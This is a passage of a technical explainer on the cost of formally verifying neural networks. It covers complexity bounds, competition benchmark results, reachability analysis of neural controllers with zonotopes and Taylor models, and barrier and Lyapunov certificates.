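y = |x₁ − ½| + … + |xₙ − ½| − ReLU(1 − t₁) − … − ReLU(1 − tₘ)

where tⱼ is the sum of the three terms in clause j, and each absolute value takes two ReLU neurons. For inputs from 0 to 1, the absolute values add up to at most n/2, and they reach n/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. Every false clause then subtracts 1. So the property "y is always below n/2" holds exactly when no choice satisfies the formula.

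For the formula (X₁ or X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃) and (not X₂ or X₃ or X₄), the network has 4 inputs and 11 neurons, and the critical value is 2. With all inputs at 0 (false), the first clause is false and y = 1. With only X₃ true, all three clauses are true and y = 2, which is a counterexample.

Verification is therefore hard even for shallow networks. Sälzer and Lange also proved that it is hard without unusual weights, even when every weight and bias is zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number.

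These results concern the worst queries of each size, and many others are easy. The 2026 competition included 100 random 3-SAT formulas translated into networks with one hidden layer. The formulas had between 2 and 100 variables, so the largest had about 10³⁰ possible assignments. According to Ladner and colleagues, four tools settled all 100, with a limit of 100 seconds each. Formulas of this size are small for modern logic solvers, and the tools seem to benefit from shortcuts similar to the ones those solvers use.

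### A fixed number of inputs

The translation gives every variable its own input, so larger formulas need networks with more inputs. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2021) examines the case where the number of inputs stays fixed and only the number of neurons grows.

In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches on or off along a flat boundary in the input space. The boundary is a point if there is one input, a line if there are two, and a hyperplane in general. The boundaries divide the input space into regions. The network is linear within each region, so a linear program can find the worst output there. In the example from the previous section, neurons A and B switched at 0 and 0.5, which gave three regions. Two neurons have four on-off patterns, but the fourth, with A off and B on, cannot occur because x would have to be both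 below 0 and above 0.5.

With N neurons and d inputs, the number of regions is at most

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k neurons out of N. For fixed d, this grows roughly like Nᵈ/d!, which is polynomial in N. With 300 neurons and 5 inputs there are at most about 2 × 10¹⁰ regions, compared with 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, on-off patterns. For the same 300 neurons, the limit is 45,151 with 2 inputs and about 9 × 10²⁰ with 12. From 300 inputs on, it equals 2³⁰⁰, so the formula no longer rules out any pattern.

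Having few regions helps only if a program can find them without trying every pattern. Ferlez and Shoukry used a known method that moves from one region to the next, solving linear programs along the way. Its running time grows at most like Nᵈ⁺²/d! times the time needed to solve one linear program.

Ferlez and Shoukry proved a similar result for two-level lattice networks, which take the minimum within several groups of linear functions and then the maximum of those minimums. The output can switch from one linear function to another only where the two are equal, so a network with N linear functions has N(N − 1)/2 boundaries. They tested their program on random lattice networks with 2 inputs and up to 64 linear functions. The largest had 2,016 boundaries and at most about 2 million regions, and the time to list the regions grew polynomially, as the theorem predicts.

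Polynomial growth can still require a lot of computation. The bound for lattice networks contains N²ᵈ⁺³, so with 5 inputs, doubling N raises it by a factor of 8,192. Ferlez and Shoukry also note that the number of linear pieces in a deep network can be exponential in its number of neurons. Rewriting such a network as a lattice network might therefore take exponentially more neurons, which would cancel the advantage of polynomial growth.

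For deep networks, the same count applies to each layer in turn. An ACAS Xu network has 5 inputs and 300 neurons in six layers of 50. The first layer creates at most 2.4 million regions, and each later layer can cut every existing region into up to 2.4 million pieces. That allows about 2 × 10³⁸ regions, compared with 2 × 10¹⁰ for a single layer of 300 neurons. Yet Reluplex needed only about 1,240 splits per network to prove the third ACAS Xu property. The property covers a small box that contains few of the regions, and the solver could settle many of those together.

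### Covering the inputs with a grid

Engineers can also limit the work by ignoring the neurons and dividing the input space into small boxes. Cutting the range of each of d inputs into k equal parts gives kᵈ boxes to check.

The number of parts per input, k, depends on how quickly the output can change and how far it stays below the limit set by the property. Suppose that each input has a range of length R, that the output changes by at most L when every input changes by at most 1, and that the true output always stays at least m below the limit. Every point in a box is within R/(2k) of the centre along each input, so its output differs from the output at the centre by at most LR/(2k). If this is no more than m, one evaluation at the centre verifies the property for the whole box. Any k of at least LR/(2m) is therefore enough. With R = 1, L = 10 and m = 0.5, that means 10 parts per input.

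The table shows the resulting number of boxes for 5 inputs, as in ACAS Xu, for 12 inputs describing a quadrotor's position, orientation and motion, and for the 3,072 inputs of a 32 by 32 pixel colour image. The times assume 10,000 boxes per second. The runs by Zhou and colleagues on ACAS Xu and a simulated quadrotor work out at 10,000 to 14,000 cases per second.

| Parts per input | 5 inputs | 12 inputs | 3,072 inputs |
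|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 (instant) | 4,096 (0.4 seconds) | about 10⁹²⁵ |
| 10 | 100,000 (10 seconds) | 10¹² (3 years) | 10³⁰⁷² |
| 100 | 10¹⁰ (12 days) | 10²⁴ (3 × 10¹² years) | 10⁶¹⁴⁴ |

If the true output comes twice as close to the limit, the margin m halves, k doubles, and the number of boxes rises by a factor of 32 with 5 inputs and 4,096 with 12. An engineer who can accept a slightly weaker property may therefore save more time that way than by using faster hardware.

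A real solver needs fewer boxes than a uniform grid because it keeps boxes large where the property holds by a wide margin and cuts only where the output comes close to the limit. With 12 inputs, this can reduce the running time from years to hours. It cannot help with 3,072 inputs if the proof requires even one cut along each, so solvers for images split on neurons instead.

### What the 2026 competition measured

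The annual competition gives the broadest set of measurements. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports 12 benchmarks in the main track, which grew to 24 by 2026. Each benchmark is a set of related queries. In 2026, the time limit averaged 141 seconds per query and ranged from 20 seconds in one benchmark to about 20 minutes in another. Most tools ran on a rented machine with one graphics processor.

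Of the 3,373 queries, α,β-CROWN proved 1,982, found counterexamples for 1,182 and left 209 unresolved. SuperSimple, which never splits, resolved 1,551. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so a false property can often be refuted with little computation, while a proof usually requires splitting.

The following results are for α,β-CROWN:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Effective inputs | Proved | Refuted | Open |
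|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Generated pictures of a vehicle | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Quadrotor stability | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Translated 3-SAT formulas | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
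| Power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

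The first five benchmarks in the table and cersyve, which concerns safety certificates for controllers, each have at most six effective inputs. α,β-CROWN left one of their 391 queries open. In total it left 209 queries open, and 206 of those concern images in which at least 784 pixel values can vary. These include 6 of the 72 queries about an object detector that takes 8,112 numbers as input.

But a query with many inputs is not always hard. SuperSimple settled 149 of the 150 malware queries, which have about 4,000 inputs each, but only 92 of the 186 ACAS Xu queries, which have five. For nearly all the malware properties that hold, the rough bounds were already tight enough to prove them. The ACAS Xu properties allow their inputs to vary over much wider ranges, so the same kind of bound is often too loose.

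### Why these success rates do not carry over to deployments

The competition's queries are not a random sample of what engineers need to verify. Developers and researchers propose the benchmarks, and participants vote on which ones enter the main track. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24. A benchmark's time limits are normally supposed to total at most six hours, which excludes any query that needs days.

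Proposers also filter their queries. For the vision transformers, they removed images if a quick attack found a counterexample or a simple bound gave a proof, so the 77 open queries come from a harder set than average. This filtering also makes mistakes harder to catch. Another tool, ACT, reported all 200 queries as proved, and few known counterexamples remained to expose a mistake. The power grid proposers adjusted the size of the disturbances and the permitted violations based on whether a simple attack succeeded.

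The benchmark of 60 queries about specially trained image classifiers shows how much the choice of queries affects the share that a tool settles. Its proposer started from the 60,000 queries mentioned in the first section, of which α,β-CROWN had settled 95% within 1,000 seconds each. For each of six networks, he chose ten queries: four that had taken less than 100 seconds, three that had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds, and three that had timed out. In the competition, the same tool settled 63% of these 60 queries on the same networks, with an average limit of six minutes.

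The selection can also make a benchmark easier than the real task. Some database systems use several networks in sequence, where the output of the first determines which one runs next. A benchmark based on these systems replaces the sequence with one larger network, because verifiers support the switching step poorly or not at all. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 queries in that benchmark, but an engineer verifying the original system would still have to handle the switching step.

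### Parameters and unstable neurons

The number of parameters is an especially poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. In the table, α,β-CROWN settled every query about the network with 138 million parameters but only 62% of those about the vision transformers, which have fewer than 80,000. Selection explains part of this reversal. But the quadrotor benchmark has one of the smallest networks in the table, with 275 parameters, and only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its properties.

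The number of parameters mainly affects how long each bound takes to compute, because the solver has to pass its limits through every layer. The total time is roughly the time per bound multiplied by the number of cases, which can vary by many orders of magnitude. Some parameters add no real complexity. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters because their proposer rewrote many separate paths as one fully connected network, and many of the weights are zero. The function still has only 2 inputs, and four sound tools settled all 32 queries.

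*Verified SHAP* (2026) measured running time on a related task, using verification methods to compute exactly how much each input contributed to a network's output. On mushroom classifiers of increasing size, the running time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters, except for a large jump between the networks with one and two neurons, where the number of splits also jumped. According to the paper, size affects the time only indirectly, through the complexity of the boundary between the classes. The experiment used a single mushroom and a simple task, so the linear growth may not hold elsewhere.

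The number of unstable neurons is a better guide because it limits the number of cases. U unstable ReLU neurons produce at most 2ᵁ cases, so each neuron that a solver can prove stable halves the worst-case search, as Zhou and colleagues note. For an activation function with K linear pieces, the limit is Kᵁ.

*Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) measured this growth on a digit classifier with five layers of 100 neurons, using a MILP solver with a chosen number of neurons encoded exactly and the rest relaxed. For the image tested, solving time grew exponentially with the number of exact neurons, apart from a flat stretch in the middle. The paper also found that fixing the number of exact neurons in advance gave a better balance of time and accuracy than encoding every neuron exactly and stopping the solver at a time limit.

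The clearest evidence that unstable neurons cause the difficulty comes from changing their number while keeping the function the same. Suppose a neuron always receives a value z between 2 and 4. It is stable and returns z. The following expression also equals z for every possible input:

3 + ReLU(z − 3) − ReLU(3 − z)

Both of its neurons are unstable, because z can be above or below 3. At z = 3, the triangle relaxation now allows the result to be as high as 3.5, although the correct value is still 3. A solver has to split to remove this error, which the original network did not have.

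ReluSplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, deliberately makes stable neurons unstable in this sense. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* reports that the changed queries are significantly harder for leading verifiers, even though the correct answers stay the same. In the 2026 competition, a benchmark that mixed original and changed queries contained 96 true properties. α,β-CROWN proved all of them, PyRAT proved 70 and SuperSimple proved 28. An engineer could accidentally make a network harder to verify in the same way, for example by converting it into a format that represents simple operations with additional ReLU neurons.

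Training can also make a network easier to verify. In *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, Liu et al. (2025) trained image classifiers so that neurons tend to keep the same state when the input changes slightly. This reduced the number of unstable neurons and tightened the bounds, and the networks remained easy to verify as the permitted changes grew. If training is still under way, using such a method may help verification more than choosing a smaller network.

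The count U gives only an upper limit on the work. The digit classifier that Tjeng and colleagues verified in 3.5 seconds per image had an average of 121 unstable neurons, and 2¹²¹ is about 3 × 10³⁶. A relaxation was good enough for most of these neurons because they had so little effect on the result. A proof is therefore feasible when U is low and may still be feasible when U is high.

The published studies do not provide a formula for converting the number of inputs and unstable neurons into hours. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, trained models to predict from features of a query and its search whether the run will time out. Stopping the runs that were predicted to time out cut the total running time by 64% on average, with a comparable number of proofs. This helps someone with thousands of similar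 queries, but it does not give a general cost formula for a new kind of network. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* may help to build one, since it generates queries whose correct answers are known in advance and uses them to study how verifiers fail.

### A procedure for estimating the cost

An engineer can get a usable estimate in about a day with the following steps:

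1. Count the inputs that vary and the bits they contain. If the total is below about 50 bits, enumeration is probably the best method.
2. Search for a counterexample for a few minutes. If the property is false, there is a good chance that this ends the matter.
3. Compute linear bounds once for the whole input set and count the unstable neurons. If the bounds prove the property, no estimate is necessary. With 30 unstable neurons there are at most about a billion cases, or 30 hours at 10,000 cases per second. With 40, the limit is already 3.5 years. A large network will process fewer cases per second, so the engineer should measure the actual speed.
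4. If the number of inputs is small, draw about 1,000 random boxes that each cover 1/k of every input's range. Increase k until the bounds settle nearly all of them, then calculate kᵈ. With k = 16, a network with 5 inputs needs about a million boxes, which take less than 2 minutes. With 8 inputs the same k leads to 5 days, and with 12 inputs to 900 years.
5. Cut the input set into a few thousand larger boxes, run the complete verifier on a random sample of them and multiply the average time by the number of boxes. This usually gives a lower and more realistic figure than step 4, because the verifier can keep large boxes where the property is easy. For local robustness, the sample should consist of typical inputs instead of boxes.

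The sample in step 5 must be large enough to include slow cases. Suppose 5% of the boxes reach a limit of 1,000 seconds and the others take 10 seconds on average. The slow boxes take 84% of the total time, but a random sample of 20 boxes has a 36% chance of containing none of them. The boxes that time out also need further splitting, so counting each as 1,000 seconds still underestimates the total time.

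Estimates based on even careful counts of inputs and neurons have a wide margin of error. All 45 ACAS Xu networks have 5 inputs and 300 neurons, but on the first 45 queries in the 2026 benchmark, all of them true, ACT took between 1.0 and 99 seconds per query, while PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8. In the previous section's experiments, a different training method changed the average time by a factor of 39, and clipping reduced the number of cases by a factor of up to 27.

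Judging by these differences, an estimate based only on inputs and neurons could plausibly be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. Sample runs with the intended verifier might reduce this to a factor of 10 if they include enough slow cases. When each input is divided into ten parts, adding or removing just two inputs changes the estimate by a factor of 100. A run forecast to take one week for a network with 8 inputs could therefore take two hours or two years, but even an error this large would not make it possible to cover the full range of 3,072 pixel values with a grid.

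## Adding time: networks that control a moving system

A network that steers a vehicle or balances a load produces a new output many times a second, and each output affects the inputs that follow. A proof about such a system therefore has to cover the closed loop over a stated time horizon.

In each control step, a sensor measures the state x of the physical system, for example its position, speed and tilt. The network N turns the state into a control action u, such as a motor force, and the equations of motion F determine the next state:

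uₖ = N(xₖ) and xₖ₊₁ = F(xₖ, uₖ)

Here k counts the control steps. Engineers call the physical system the plant. Between two measurements, the controller usually holds u constant.

Suppose a machine has to balance upright, and x is its tilt in degrees. Left alone, the tilt grows by a fifth in each step, and the motor can correct it by at most 1 degree per step. A controller with two ReLU neurons is enough:

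xₖ₊₁ = 1.2xₖ + uₖ, with uₖ = 1 − ReLU(xₖ + 1) + ReLU(xₖ − 1)

For tilts from −1 to 1 degree, the network outputs −x, so the next tilt is 0.2x. For larger tilts, it outputs the motor's limit, 1 degree against the tilt. A tilt of 4 degrees then falls to 3.8. At 5 degrees, the motor can only hold the machine steady. A tilt of 6 degrees grows to 6.2, and the machine eventually falls over.

### How a verifier follows the loop

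A reachability tool starts with a set of possible states. It passes this set through the network to get a set of possible control actions, then passes the states and actions through the equations of motion to get a set that contains every possible next state. It repeats this until the end of the time horizon and checks each set for forbidden states. If the controlled system moves continuously, the tool also has to enclose the states between measurements.

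Xie and Alanwar (2026) prove by induction in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* that this procedure is sound. If the computed set contains every state the system can be in at step k, the set computed from it contains every state the system can be in at step k + 1. The computed sets may contain states that the system never reaches, so if one overlaps with the forbidden states, the result is only "unknown".

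A tool could chain copies of the network and the system it controls into one long network and give it to an ordinary solver. For a controller with 192 neurons and a horizon of 50 steps, the chain contains 9,600 neurons, plus whatever is needed to represent the equations of motion. Most tools for closed loops therefore work step by step.

### How errors accumulate

The simplest tool would pass only intervals from one step to the next. If the tilt of the balancing machine is between −1 and 1, then 1.2x lies between −1.2 and 1.2 and the correction u lies between −1 and 1. The tool would add these to get a next tilt between −2.2 and 2.2. The true range is only −0.2 to 0.2, because the motor always pushes against the tilt, but the intervals do not include that information. After three steps the computed limit is 5.4 degrees, at which the machine would fall, while the true tilt is at most 0.008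 degrees.

Some early tools had a similar weakness because they bounded the network's output separately and passed the bounds to another program that handled the plant. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) notes that early approaches often had large over-approximation errors. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) instead describes the network and the plant by formulas in the same variables. In the example, such a tool can keep u = −x and calculate the exact result, 1.2x − x = 0.2x.

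Errors also build up when no network is involved. Consider a square of possible states that rotates by 45 degrees in each step, as the position and speed of an object on a spring do when drawn on suitable scales. The square never grows. But a tool that stores only upright boxes has to draw a new box around the tilted square, and this box is √2 times as wide. In the next step the tool rotates the whole box, including corners that the system cannot reach. Zhang (2026), in *Covers for Initial Value Problem*, works through eight of these steps for a square of width 0.1. Continuing the same calculation gives:

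| Steps | True width | Width of the computed box | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 16-fold |
| 10 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 32-fold |
| 50 | 0.1 | 3.4 million | 3 × 10⁷-fold |

A controller that acts ten times a second takes 50 steps in five seconds. If a verifier encloses the system's possible states in a box aligned with the axes at each step, the box can grow even while the system is settling down, because each new box can include states the system can't reach. This is called the wrapping effect. For example, suppose the possible states form a square that rotates 45 degrees and shrinks by 10% at each step. After 50 steps, the square's true width is 0.5% of the original, but the computed box is about 170,000 times as wide as at the start.

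*Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2022) gives the general condition for linear loops of the form xₙ₊₁ = Axₙ + b. The true states converge if the spectral radius of the matrix A, its long-run growth factor per step, is below 1. The boxes may still diverge if the spectral radius of |A|, the same matrix without its minus signs, is above 1. In the shrinking example, the two spectral radii are 0.9 and 1.27.

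### Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes

One remedy is to let the box rotate with the system. Zhang compared the two approaches by covering the rotating square with small boxes to a fixed accuracy. The number of boxes kept growing when the tool redrew an upright box at every step, but stayed at 85 throughout the full turn when the tool tracked the square's orientation.

Taylor models extend this idea to curved motion. A Taylor model describes each state variable by a polynomial in the starting deviations, plus an interval that bounds all errors. For the square, let the position start at 1 + 0.05a and the speed at 0.05b, where a and b vary from −1 to 1. After a turn of 45 degrees, the position is

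0.707 + 0.035a + 0.035b

and the speed has a similar formula. The next turn combines the two formulas, and terms that belong together can cancel. After eight turns the position is again 1 + 0.05a, apart from small errors in the interval.

To compute these polynomials, a tool rewrites the equations of motion as an integral equation, in which the state at time t equals the starting state plus the integral of its rate of change. It inserts a first guess for the motion, integrates, and repeats with the result. According to *Rigorous lower bounds for the domains of definition of extended generating functions* (2025), this approach avoids the wrapping effect to very high order, so it can follow extended starting sets over long periods.

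The drawback is that the polynomials can have many terms. A polynomial of degree 4 has up to 70 terms in 4 variables and 1,820 in 12, and the tool needs one polynomial for each state variable. The error interval is still a box, so it is subject to the wrapping effect once it becomes large.

A polynomial zonotope is described like an ordinary zonotope, but it also allows powers and products of its coefficients, so its shape can be curved. If the horizontal position x stays between −1 and 1 and the vertical position after one second is x², the possible end points form a parabola, which the polynomial zonotope (a, a²) describes exactly. Zhang points out that any convex set containing this parabola must also contain the point (0, 1), which differs from every point on the curve by at least 0.618 in one of the two coordinates. Convex sets therefore introduce an error here that better arithmetic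 cannot remove.

*Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) uses these sets for the network as well as the plant. The method replaces each unstable neuron with a quadratic function and adds an interval for the error. If the neuron's input z varies from −1 to 1, the function can be 0.25(z + 1)², which exceeds the true output by at most 0.25. The straight band of an ordinary zonotope has a height of 0.5, so the quadratic function halves the uncertainty. However, squaring creates new terms in every layer, and to keep their number manageable, the tool has to replace small terms with a simpler set, which adds more error.

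The type of polynomial can also matter. A Taylor polynomial is most accurate near one point, while a Chebyshev polynomial keeps the largest error over an interval small. Xie and Alanwar compared the two for the sigmoid function, a smooth activation function with outputs between 0 and 1. On the interval from −4 to 4, a Taylor polynomial of degree 10 is off by up to 3.46, and a Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree by at most 0.00044. Raising the degree makes the Taylor error on this interval worse, because the sigmoid's Taylor series around 0 converges only up to a distance of π.

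The advantage of Chebyshev polynomials was much smaller in closed loops. On most of the examples with smooth controllers or plants, they allowed starting sets 1.05 to 1.67 times as wide. The boxes that store the remainders introduced errors in both versions.

### Splitting the starting set

Splitting works for closed loops as well as single queries. The tool cuts the starting set into smaller sets and follows each one separately. Curvature errors shrink faster than the width of the set, so the bounds for the smaller sets often stay tight when those for the original set would grow uncontrollably. The runs are independent, so they can proceed in parallel.

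Zhang's analysis of plants without a controller shows how the number of pieces can grow. Let n be the number of state variables, w the width of the starting set, ε the permitted excess and g a bound on how much the distance between neighbouring paths can grow before the end. The number of pieces is then at most proportional to

(2wg/ε)ⁿ

With w = 0.8, ε = 0.1 and g = 3, the expression is about 2,300 for two state variables and 12 billion for six. If neighbouring paths keep separating, g grows exponentially with the horizon. A stabilising controller helps because it brings the paths together.

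This is a worst case, and a tool can save work by cutting only the directions that need it. On one simple loop, Xie and Alanwar always halved the widest side. The Taylor version then covered starting sets with two to four pieces, where the Chebyshev version used one to three.

### What the 2026 competition proved

Developers compare their closed-loop tools every year at ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition for the verification of physical systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks. The controllers have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, so they are far smaller than the image classifiers that tools can analyse in single queries.

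CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds for the network with Taylor models for the plant, and JuliaReach combines zonotopes with Taylor models. The table shows the time in seconds for a proof, with the number of pieces in brackets where the tool split the starting set evenly or by hand:

| Benchmark | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
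| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 (12) |
| Cart with rotating weight, ReLU controller | 4 | 20 | 9.0 | 2.9 (12) | 66 (240) |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 20 | no proof | 67 (225) | 825 (72) |
| Car-like robot | 4 | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 (21) |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 | 3,466 (1,024) | no proof |
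| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | no proof | no proof | no proof |
| CartPole | 4 | 500 | no proof | no proof | no proof |

CORA proved the quadrotor property about a hundred times faster than CROWN-Reach, probably because polynomial zonotopes kept more of the relation between the state and the control action. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers reduced the starting range of each varying quantity to a hundredth of its original width. Six quantities vary at the start, so the reduced starting set has 10⁻¹² of the original volume. On the double pendulum, however, CORA returned "unknown", while the other two tools found proofs by splitting.

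CartPole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, has only four state variables, but the controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that such frequent control steps make the computed sets looser. CORA proved the property in 227 seconds after its developers cut each side of the starting set to 40% of its original length, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume.

The docking benchmark limits the spacecraft's speed according to its distance from the target. Simulations satisfy the limit, but the sets CORA computes grow explosively over time. JuliaReach proved the limit holds for half the range of each of the two starting speeds, which is a quarter of the starting set's volume. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear limit. The small margin probably contributes too. In the least favourable corner of the starting set, the spacecraft moves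 at 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403.

False properties were much easier to settle. An airplane benchmark with 12 state variables and a second double pendulum both violate their requirements. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each showed this in less than seven seconds by following the system from single starting points.

The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network updates its output continuously instead of holding it between measurements. The single pendulum meets the requirement when the network updates every 0.05 seconds but not when it updates continuously, so a proof applies only to the controller timing it assumes.

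The tools are getting faster but are not solving many new problems. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) reported speed-ups of up to tenfold. In 2026 JuliaReach cut its time for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14, but the set of solved benchmarks was essentially the same as in 2025.

### How small the starting sets are

These proofs cover far less than you would expect from the benchmarks' names. The quadrotor's starting position and velocity can be anywhere within 0.4 of zero in each direction, but every angle and rotation rate must start at exactly zero, so the proof doesn't cover a drone that starts with a one-degree tilt. In the attitude benchmark, each of the six quantities varies by only 0.01.

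For the cart with the rotating weight, the four state variables must stay between −2 and 2. The starting set spans 0.1 in each variable, so it would take 40⁴, or 2.56 million, such sets to fill the permitted region. At CORA's 9 seconds per set, checking them all would take almost nine months. Even that would not prove the whole region safe, because some states near its edge will leave it whatever the controller does.

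The cruise control benchmark can be verified quickly enough to extend it to more starting conditions. It covers a car travelling at 30 to 30.2 metres per second behind another travelling at 32 to 32.2, which brakes in one particular way. Both cars start with zero acceleration. Covering a range of 20 metres per second for each car would require 10,000 sets of starting conditions, which JuliaReach could check in about 1.4 hours at 0.5 seconds each. If both starting accelerations also varied and each range had to be divided into 20 parts, the total would rise to 23 days. Different braking patterns would add further dimensions.

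The methods can sometimes handle larger starting sets than the published ones. Xie and Alanwar widened the set for the cart with a sigmoid controller until their bounds failed within ten control steps. The Taylor version worked up to 76 times the published width and the Chebyshev version up to 102 times. These results apply to a discrete-time model and show only that the bounds remained usable. The cart itself would violate the published safety limits at much smaller widths.

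The same experiment shows that the horizon alone is a poor predictor of difficulty. At 52 times the published width, the Taylor version kept usable bounds for 32 control steps and the Chebyshev version for 40. At 40 times the published width, both kept them for more than 640 steps. Below a certain width, the controller apparently shrinks the set faster than the calculation enlarges it, so additional steps add little error, while above that width the errors grow with each step and the bounds soon become unusable.

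### Training a controller for verification

The navigation benchmark measures how much the training method matters. A robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal within 30 control steps. The benchmark includes two controllers with the same architecture, two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The developers trained one with ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights after trying single states. They trained the other on sets of states, so each adjustment accounted for every output that a small uncertainty in the state could cause.

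CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting to verify the ordinary controller, but only 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on sets. CROWN-Reach used 640 pieces and took 135 seconds for the ordinary controller, compared with 25 pieces and 22 seconds for the set-trained one. JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained controller, which took 7.6 seconds.

Training a controller for robustness does not guarantee that it meets its requirement. Of the two double pendulum controllers, the one labelled "more robust" violates its requirement. That requirement is stricter than the one for the "less robust" controller, so the two results do not show which controller is better.

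### Proofs without a time limit

A reachability proof for 50 steps covers nothing at step 51. An invariant set removes this limit. Let F(x, N(x)) be the state that follows x. A set S proves that the system is safe forever if it satisfies three conditions:

- S contains every starting state;
- S contains no forbidden state;
- for every x in S, the next state F(x, N(x)) is also in S.

For the balancing machine, S can be all tilts from −4 to 4 degrees. The third condition is then a single query with one input:

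for all x: if −4 ≤ x ≤ 4, then −4 ≤ 1.2x + N(x) ≤ 4

When the current tilt x is between −1 and 1 degrees, the next tilt is 0.2x. When x is between 1 and 4, the next tilt is 1.2x − 1, which is at most 3.8, and the negative side mirrors this. So a machine that starts within 4 degrees of upright never tilts further than that. The range from −6 to 6 fails the test because a tilt of 6 leads to 6.2, which is outside the range.

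A reachability tool can sometimes find such a proof itself. If all the sets it computes are safe and one of them lies entirely inside the starting set, every later path repeats a case the tool has already covered.

A barrier function B describes the invariant set as the states where B(x) ≤ 0. B must be at most 0 at every starting state and above 0 at every forbidden state. Whenever B(x) ≤ 0, the next value B(F(x, N(x))) must also be at most 0. For the balancing machine, B(x) = |x| − 4 works. If time is continuous and B is smooth, the condition on the next value can be replaced by requiring B to decrease along the motion wherever B(x) = 0, since no path can then cross from negative to positive values.

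A Lyapunov function V proves that the system also settles at a target state, taken here as x = 0. On a region where V is at most some constant c, the conditions are:

V(0) = 0, and for every other x: V(x) > 0 and V(F(x, N(x))) < V(x)

If V and the loop are continuous and the region is closed and bounded, every path that starts in the region stays in it and approaches the target. For the balancing machine, V(x) = |x| satisfies the conditions for tilts up to 4 degrees. Above 1 degree, V falls by at least 0.2 per step, so the tilt drops to 1 degree or less within 15 steps. After that, each step reduces the tilt to a fifth of its previous value.

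These conditions replace a long calculation with one whole-domain query over the chosen region. The amount of computation no longer depends on the time horizon, and the effective input dimension is the number of state variables plus the number of uncertain disturbances. However, the region is usually much larger than an ARCH-COMP starting set, so more neurons are unstable across it and the verifier has to split more often.

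Someone also has to find a suitable function. A box-shaped barrier can fail even when the system is safe, just as a square is not invariant under a 45-degree rotation, because its corners move outside, while a circle is. The right shape is hard to guess for complicated systems, so researchers train a second network to represent it.

### Learned certificates

Developers usually train the certificate, and often the controller too, on sampled states until the conditions hold for those samples. A verifier then searches the whole region for a state that violates them. If it finds one, the developers add it to the training data and train again. If it proves that none exists, the certificate is valid, however it was trained.

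A good formula reduces the number of conditions left to check. For a Lyapunov function, the developer can use a network φ and set

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(0)| + c·(|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), with c > 0

This function is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else, whatever the weights of φ are, so only its decrease from one step to the next needs a proof. Very close to the target, that decrease is so small that approximate bounds usually cannot confirm it. Developers therefore often leave out a tiny region around the target and prove only that the system enters it and stays there.

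The cersyve benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues include in the 2026 neural network competition, tests safety certificates over the entire bounded state space of control tasks with two to six variables. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 of the benchmark's queries. The benchmark combines the parts of the control loop into ordinary network queries, so tools that were not built for closed loops can compete.

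Lyapunov functions can take much longer to verify. In the same competition, only two tools proved any of the quadrotor stability queries, and the separate quadrotor run by Zhou and colleagues took 22 hours. CORA completed a quadrotor proof in 33 seconds, but that proof covers only five seconds of flight from a small set of level starting positions. The systems and models also differ, so the two methods can't be compared directly by these times.

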